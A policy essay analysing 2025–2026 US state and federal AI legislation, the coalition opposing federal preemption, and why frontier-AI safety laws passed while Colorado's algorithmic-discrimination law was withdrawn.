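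MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI* describes a letter in which legislators from 42 states made a similar case. They feared for consumer privacy and for laws against AI that discriminates against workers and homebuyers. ARI, which has a strong interest in frontier laws, helped write the letter, as Senator Mike Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* acknowledges. So ARI used discrimination and privacy to defend the states' power to pass frontier laws, which is the reverse of using fears of catastrophe to win support for rules on discrimination and privacy.

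In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026"* (2026), Ben Winters complained that the draft did not protect people's data. The presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave it a "hard no", and Chip Roy, a conservative Texas congressman, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner.

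The sponsors gave some ground in July with the FRONTIER Act, which *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) calls a risk-based national framework. It would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, and generally left regulation of AI's use to the states. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, presents this as an answer to critics of the draft, which is better evidence of the campaign's influence than the campaigners' own press releases.

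### Twenty organisations write to the Senate

In September, Senate negotiators had a draft bill that would override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). They were also considering requiring developers to guard against catastrophic risks and giving the government power to block unsafe models. Two days later, on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 19 other organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders.

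Their three main demands were that the government set binding safety standards, that independent auditors examine advanced models and how companies develop them, and that any federal law be a minimum that states could exceed. They wrote that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", and cited whistleblowers' accounts and the summer's incidents with AI agents.

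The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute all signed, and one would expect this language from them. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen also signed, though none of them began as an AI safety group. In 2023 the best-known warning of extinction came mainly from scientists and company executives. Three years later, organisations that test consumer products and campaign for fair elections signed a similar one.

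The letter does not contain the words "discrimination", "privacy", "bias" or "civil rights". It mentions whistleblowers and children's chatbots as other matters that deserve attention. Two months earlier, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) and 29 other organisations had written to a commission of House Democrats to set out very different priorities. They wanted Congress to write disparate-impact liability into law, so that people could sue over software that harms a protected group more than others, without having to prove that anyone intended the harm.

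| | Civil-rights letter, 16 July | Senate letter, 16 September |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | For unequal effects in jobs, housing, credit, health care and other areas | Of advanced models and their development |
| Liability | Disparate-impact claims, with a right for individuals to sue | Not mentioned |
| Privacy | Limits on what companies collect and how long they keep it | Not mentioned |
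| Jobs | Money for retraining | Not mentioned |
| State laws | No preemption | A federal minimum that states can exceed |

The two letters agree fully only on state laws. Only ARI, Public Citizen and Demand Progress Action signed both.

The Leadership Conference, the NAACP, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Lawyers' Committee, the National Urban League, UnidosUS and the National Fair Housing Alliance did not sign the September letter. The trade unions did not sign it either, and neither did the Center for Democracy & Technology or the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which work on privacy. Most of these organisations had signed at least one of the other letters against preemption.

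Their absence doesn't prove that they refused. Perhaps nobody asked them, or they had no time to consult their members. They might also have disliked the September letter's sentence about existential risk, or been unwilling to ask for "a strong floor" that contained nothing about civil rights. In July they had told House Democrats that civil-rights protections should be the foundation of any comprehensive AI law.

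The audience may explain the omission. The July letter went only to Democrats, while the September letter was meant to persuade a Senate with a Republican majority, and the Institute for Family Studies signed it. A paragraph on racial bias might have lost it some conservative support. The Leadership Conference would probably answer that 75 percent of people in its own poll favoured making companies prove that their AI does not discriminate in jobs, loans and housing, and that support was strong in both parties. Even so, senators can ignore a popular idea if their party's leaders dislike it.

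Public Citizen's position is the most awkward. In June it criticised the House draft for leaving out discrimination in housing and employment, but three months later it signed a letter that also left them out. It can fairly say that the letter describes its demands as a minimum, and that the demand on state laws covers more than frontier AI, because a state allowed to exceed federal rules could pass a law on hiring software. To that extent, the letter used fear of catastrophe to defend rules against present harms, though few readers would have noticed.

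### Candidates and a court case

On 7 October the campaign turned to the midterm elections. Guardrails Action, which had signed the June letter, warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). The same morning, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, was targeting both Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts.

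The super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, describes its supporters as a "big tent" of union members, parents, AI safety researchers, and progressives who have spent decades working on corporate power and civil rights. By that description, the alliance is broader than the one behind the September letter. It is also easier to keep together, because members need only agree on which candidates to oppose. A union member can vote against a candidate because of layoffs and a safety researcher because of bioweapons, so the winner has to work out what each of them wanted.

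On 12 November, Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued five AI developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) says the suit aims to stop the development of systems that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks". This demand is more radical than the September letter's, which would have let companies continue under binding standards.

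None of the four plaintiffs is primarily a civil-rights organisation. Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online, so the case brought together consumer, child-safety and AI safety groups, much as the September letter had. Discrimination and privacy were again missing from the headline. A win for the plaintiffs might force a company to halt work on its most capable models, but it would not stop employers from using biased hiring software they already had.

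Public Citizen took part in nearly every stage, from the civil-rights letter of June 2025 to the lawsuit. ARI and Demand Progress also moved between the two camps. Much of the contact between them depends on a few well-connected members, as it does among the co-authors that Roytburg and Miller mapped. An alliance like that can form quickly but could lose its link to civil-rights groups if one or two organisations changed their priorities.

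### From bail to frontier models

Sneha Revanur, a Californian high-school student, founded Encode in 2020 as Encode Justice to oppose a state ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with computerised risk estimates. The software would have helped decide who stayed in jail before trial, and opponents feared that it would repeat the racial bias in past arrests. Voters rejected the measure that November.

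Three years later, Encode joined the Future of Life Institute in calling for policies on both present harms and emerging threats. It sponsored California's 2025 frontier AI law, and in 2026 it campaigned against the House draft and signed the September letter. By then it had dropped "Justice" from its name and called itself Encode AI.

Encode's attention moved towards catastrophic risk, the direction Seth Baum predicted in 2018. It did not sign the civil-rights letter of July 2026, and the letter it did sign in September would have done nothing about the bail algorithm it was founded to fight. Its history could also be read as proof that young people who come to AI through civil rights can take catastrophe seriously too. They did not have to stop caring about bail, and the state powers they defended in 2026 would still let California regulate bail software.

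We can't tell from one group how often this happens. Encode's leaders may have turned to frontier laws because they thought they could win, since legislatures had become more willing to pass those laws than rules on bias. A better example for the linking strategy would be a safety group that began by working on extinction risk and later put its own staff and money into a law on hiring discrimination. ARI's signature on the July letter is a small step in that direction.

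### A quarrel about surveillance

Mass surveillance should be an easier subject for cooperation than hiring, since privacy campaigners and safety researchers both have reasons to fear it. The subject became prominent in early 2026, when Anthropic, a company known for warning about AI catastrophe, clashed with the Pentagon over whether the military could use its models for mass surveillance of Americans.

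The dispute had little visible effect on the campaign against preemption. The June letter from more than 130 groups does not mention surveillance. The July civil-rights letter cites a widespread fear that AI will make mass surveillance possible. ARI signed it, but the Future of Life Institute, Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI did not. Those three groups signed the September letter, which mentions national security but not surveillance. The letters were mainly about other laws, so these omissions are weak evidence that no lasting partnership on surveillance formed. Still, such a partnership would probably have shown up somewhere in them.

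The clearest cooperation that year between a privacy organisation and a safety-minded one was a letter to the White House. The Center for Democracy & Technology and ARI led the letter, which asked the White House to publish its rules for reviewing frontier models before their release, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Officials had shown the outline to a few technology companies but not to the public. Both organisations could object to the secrecy without agreeing on whether the reviewers should look for pathogens or for bias.

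### Three proposals that leave state laws alone

By 4 December 2026 Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. They differ in how much they ask of developers:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
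- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm other people.

All of them meet the September letter's demand on state laws, but the FRONTIER Act does not meet the letter's demand for binding standards. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule is the part most likely to interest a rejected job applicant, who is one of those "other people". Whether she could use it would depend on whether a biased recommendation counted as an action by the model and whether the developer or the employer was to blame.

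The coalition can claim some credit for narrowing the proposed override of state AI laws. The moratorium would have overridden nearly all of them for ten years. By the following summer, the sponsors of the House draft were asking to override a much narrower list for three years, and seven weeks later they narrowed the list again. Each time, the sponsors cut back the part that the campaigners had objected to.

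But Republican governors and conservative activists would have resisted preemption without help from safety groups, and the incidents of summer 2026 made it harder to argue that states should wait. The three proposals are also a selective sample. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been discussing a bill to override state laws, and preemption could return if their talks resume.

It was also easier for the alliance to block preemption than to pass a national law. Democrats had 47 votes in the Senate in 2025, so they needed four Republicans to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. A national law on hiring software would have needed 13 Republicans to end debate, and the campaigners would first have had to agree on what it should contain, which nobody had to do to vote against preemption.

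States kept the power to regulate hiring software, facial recognition and personal data, but rights groups gained no new federal duty on discrimination. The coalition also could not stop a state from weakening its own law, as Colorado did in 2026.

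## Why laws on catastrophic risk passed while Colorado's discrimination law was withdrawn

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law against algorithmic discrimination, but it replaced the law two years later, before any company had to comply. Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois enacted laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, although California's first such bill failed. Someone who favours narrow bills and concludes that legislators will support rules on catastrophe but not on discrimination would have to explain that failure. So would a rights group that concludes that fear of catastrophe pushed discrimination aside.

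### The bill Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced that bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In California, outside organisations can sponsor a bill by proposing it and campaigning for it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the sponsors were Encode Justice, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action, an economic-justice group.

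The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Developers would also have needed outside auditors and a way to shut their models down. If a model did serious harm, its developer could have owed up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or up to 30 percent for a repeat offence. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty for a first offence would have been at least $10 million.

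The sponsors gave different reasons for supporting the bill. In a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action attacked the "unchecked power" of large technology companies, much as Gideon Futerman had. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said people could support the bill without believing that an AI would wake up and kill everyone, since hackers and bioweapons were dangerous enough. Supporters also used a present harm to win votes for this bill on catastrophic risk. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reports that they cited the industry's poor record on data privacy as a reason not to let it regulate itself.

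The bill forbade unlawful discrimination only in the prices developers charged and in whom they let use their models, and it did nothing about privacy.

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 and suggested companies would leave the state. Eight members of Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi also opposed it, according to Fortune (2024). A coalition of trade associations wrote in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix the bill.

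Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. One of his objections, which a rights group might also have raised, was that the bill took no account of whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He then set up a working group on frontier models rather than asking for a bill on hiring and medical software. The bill that followed the group's report was narrower than the one he had vetoed.

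### What SB 53 gave up

Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. The table shows what Wiener and the sponsors gave up, based on the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analyses of both bills, including *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, before the cuts | SB 53, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
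| Compulsory outside audits | From 2028 | From 2030 | None |
| Main threshold | $100 million to train the model | $100 million in annual revenue | $500 million in annual revenue |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training cost, then 30 percent | $10 million | $1 million |

The cuts softened the opposition. The California Chamber of Commerce had called SB 1047 beyond repair, but it and TechNet, another trade group, opposed SB 53 only "unless amended". Anthropic supported the bill. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that the governor's office helped shape the final amendments, which made another veto less likely.

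California's *SB 53* (2025) passed the Senate 37 to 0 in May and the Assembly 45 to 7 in September. The unanimous vote is less impressive than it looks because the Senate was voting on an early version, which protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. Wiener added the safety plans and incident reports in July.

Some groups that work on present harms supported SB 53. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* lists Oakland Privacy, which campaigns against surveillance, as a supporter. A July analysis by the California Assembly also lists TechEquity Action, which works on the technology industry's effects on workers and housing. The bill never had a clause on biased hiring, but these groups lost the audits and the whistleblower protection for contractors in the negotiations.

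### New York and Illinois follow

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. In November, Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz, said it would oppose Bores's campaign for Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after the sponsors agreed to bring it closer to California's law and to cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

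This compromise was familiar by then. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had noticed that after the fight over SB 1047, state bills on frontier AI relied more on transparency and less on liability. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, still included the RAISE Act in the "AI Terrible Ten", its list of objectionable state AI laws.

In Illinois, the large developers supported SB 315 from early on. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic testified for the bill, which state senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored. OpenAI had said in 2024 that such rules should be left to Congress, but it now wanted several states to pass similar laws that would add up to a national standard.

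The main objections came from start-ups. Jeremy Kudon, who represents a coalition of them, called the bill's outside audits an "expensive requirement". Most start-ups earn far less than the bill's threshold of $500 million a year, but he argued that $500 million would not seem like much as the industry grew. The audits stayed in the bill. Amendments requested by Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the safety group Secure AI, among others, delayed the law by a year and made clear that it created no civil liability.

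The Illinois Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5. The House passed it unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Schweikert mentions no civil-rights or privacy organisation on either side.

Rights groups may have had more at stake than they realised. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the Illinois act overrides local regulation of AI. Since 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires independent bias audits of hiring software. If the Illinois provision is as broad as the law firm's summary suggests, Chicago could not pass a similar law.

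The three laws have some conservative support. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Rashad and James

In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), James Coleman, the president of Colorado's Senate, says he once applied for a job under the name Rashad and heard nothing. Two weeks later he applied for the same job as James and got it. The English tutor tried the same experiment with her date of birth. But Coleman was celebrating a bill he had co-sponsored that removed the duties that would have pushed employers to run such a test themselves.

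Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader in the Colorado Senate, sponsored both the 2024 law and its replacement. Governor Jared Polis, also a Democrat, signed the 2024 law that May but said he had reservations. Businesses objected that the law was too broad and too costly, and that they were unsure how to comply, according to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog. Legislators tried and failed to amend it in the regular session of 2025. Polis then called a special session, where they postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

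In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law, arguing that its rules on algorithmic discrimination violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. The Justice Department then asked to join the case. Within weeks the legislature had passed the replacement, and Polis signed it on 14 May. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) points out that the replacement might leave the court with little to decide.

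The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) criticised the loss of the 2024 law's main safeguards. Rodriguez defended the original law only mildly, calling it "pretty aggressive" and himself "maybe a little bit ahead of my time".

The accounts from EPIC, CBS News and Byte Back don't mention a safety group on either side. These accounts are short, so a group may have written a letter or testified without attracting attention. But safety groups had by then spent a year defending the states' power to pass laws like Colorado's, and if they had fought as hard for the law itself, EPIC would probably have noticed.

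### Strong bills and light ones

The contrast between the two subjects is much weaker if we also sort the laws by how much they demanded.

| | Duties to prevent the harm | Mainly disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | California SB 1047: vetoed | California SB 53, New York and Illinois: signed |
| Discrimination | Colorado 2024: signed, delayed, then replaced | Colorado 2026: signed |

In both rows, the demanding version failed and the lighter one became law. CBS News said Colorado's replacement had broad bipartisan support. Someone comparing the two subjects at the end of 2024 would have drawn the opposite conclusion from the one people draw now, because one governor had signed the strong bill on discrimination and another had vetoed the strong bill on catastrophic risk.

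A law's subject may still matter, since Illinois added compulsory audits to its frontier law while Colorado removed compulsory assessments from its discrimination law. But to repeat the safety groups' success, a rights group would mostly have to be willing to accept less, as they were.

### Employers, developers and Washington

One explanation is that frontier laws affect a handful of developers, while Colorado's law affected thousands of deployers. If so, sponsors should gain support by covering fewer companies, as they did when Wiener raised SB 53's revenue threshold fivefold and Colorado's replacement law narrowed the systems and decisions it covered.

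But SB 1047 also affected very few companies, and it failed. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. On that theory, rich developers should be harder to regulate than scattered employers, and they were until they decided that the bills were acceptable.

The outcomes match organised business opposition more closely than the number of businesses affected. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which large developers and trade associations fought, but signed SB 53, on which they were divided. The Illinois bill passed easily with backing from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Colorado's 2024 law is the exception, since Polis signed it despite business objections, though those objections later led to its withdrawal.

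Companies object less to laws that require less of them, so we can't tell how much the lobbying mattered apart from the content of the bills. That content does suggest why developers were easier to satisfy. The Assembly committee wrote in 2024 that SB 1047's risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. A law that makes OpenAI publish and keep a plan it already has requires little new work. Many employers in Colorado had never assessed their hiring software for bias and would have had to start.

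Federal pressure probably sped up Colorado's repeal. The executive order of December 2025 had singled out laws on algorithmic discrimination, and xAI sued shortly before the repeal. The equal-protection argument would also be very hard to make against a law on pathogens. But Polis needed little persuading, since he had doubts about the law in 2024 and supported the proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws. Legislators were also trying to weaken the law a year before xAI sued.

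Washington also put pressure on frontier AI laws. According to The New Republic, California's SB 53 became "a top target in Washington" as soon as Newsom signed it. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) describes Illinois and other states going ahead six months after the president had warned them not to. Since federal pressure did not stop California, New York or Illinois, it is unlikely to be the whole reason Colorado's discrimination law was withdrawn.

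Bullock observes that the White House became more worried about dangerous models after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. This may have helped the Illinois law pass, but it came too late to explain the laws in California and New York. There was no similar change on discrimination. In August, *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* (Brown, 2026) reported that advocates still feared federal policy would stop states from regulating biased AI.

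Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office when Colorado withdrew its law, and the Democrat who wrote the law also sponsored its replacement, so the parties' division over discrimination does not explain the withdrawal well. Partisanship helps explain why the Justice Department joined the lawsuit, and it better explains what happened in other states. In March 2025 Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill that resembled Colorado's law. Three months later Texas, also under a Republican governor, banned developing or using AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Unequal results alone are not enough to prove a violation of the Texas law. Republicans may therefore accept a rule on discrimination if it requires proof of intent, although a rejected applicant can rarely show what an employer intended.

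### Hiring rules in the states with frontier laws

According to the crowding-out argument, states that focus on catastrophic risk will neglect discrimination. Colorado is a poor example because it had no frontier AI law. When its legislators worked on AI in 2025 and 2026, they were mostly trying to weaken the discrimination law.

California and Illinois are even worse examples, because they have both kinds of rule. Regulations from California's Civil Rights Council, which apply the state's employment-discrimination law to automated decisions, took effect in October 2025, days after Newsom signed SB 53. Employers have to keep the relevant records for four years, which would be very useful to an applicant like the tutor. Whether employers tested for bias can also count for or against them in court.

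California's privacy agency also finished its regulations that September. From January 2027, businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about people, including hiring decisions, will have to tell them beforehand and explain how the technology works. In some cases people will be able to opt out. The agency had narrowed its plans after complaints from businesses and a letter from Newsom, so the privacy rules went through much the same process as SB 53.

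Illinois amended its Human Rights Act in 2024 to forbid employers to use AI in ways that result in discrimination and to require them to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. The amendment took effect in January 2026, and six months later the state also had a law on frontier AI.

Unlike Colorado's 2024 law, these rules mostly extend existing civil-rights or privacy law, and in California agencies wrote them under powers they already had. Supporters therefore didn't have to assemble a new majority for a separate AI statute. Fear of catastrophe also had little to do with the rules. Illinois passed its amendment two years before its frontier law, and California's regulators began working on theirs before SB 1047.

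Legislators in other states have also kept proposing rules on discrimination and privacy. Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, counted 726 AI bills pending in the states in March. One in Hawaii would have made deployers test for algorithmic discrimination before and after putting a system into use, and one in Minnesota would have banned the use of certain personal data to set individual prices. A pending bill, whether on discrimination or frontier AI, shows only that somebody was willing to introduce it. The New Republic mentioned frontier bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, but by late October AEI still listed only three states with frontier laws.

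The most discouraging fact for the linking strategy is that groups that supported both causes got little in return. Oakland Privacy and the trade unions helped to pass SB 53, but it gave them nothing on bias or personal data. There is no sign that they asked for more and were refused, so a group that bargained harder might do better, although it would be negotiating with sponsors who had just seen a larger bill fail.

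### Three enactments that may count as one

Three successes and one repeal are too few cases to isolate a cause, and the three successes were not independent. New York amended its law to match California's, and Illinois based its law on both. By 2026 the developers had already decided what they would accept, so Illinois legislators did not have to repeat the fight over California's SB 1047. If Colorado's 2024 law had taken effect on time and caused no obvious trouble, other states might have copied it instead.

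The states also differ in ways unrelated to catastrophic risk or discrimination. Colorado's governor, Polis, wanted only as much regulation as was necessary. A governor who liked the 2024 law could have vetoed its replacement and let the courts decide xAI's challenge.

California offers a closer comparison, because the same governor decided on both bills in the same year. On 13 October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, the state's law on catastrophic risk, Newsom vetoed SB 7, a union-backed bill that would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. He objected that it would require notices from any business using even the most innocuous tools, and he wanted to see how the privacy agency's rules worked first. But SB 7 would have covered employers across the state, while SB 53 covered only a few developers, so the comparison can't show whether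 Newsom treated the bills differently because of their subjects or because of how many businesses they covered.
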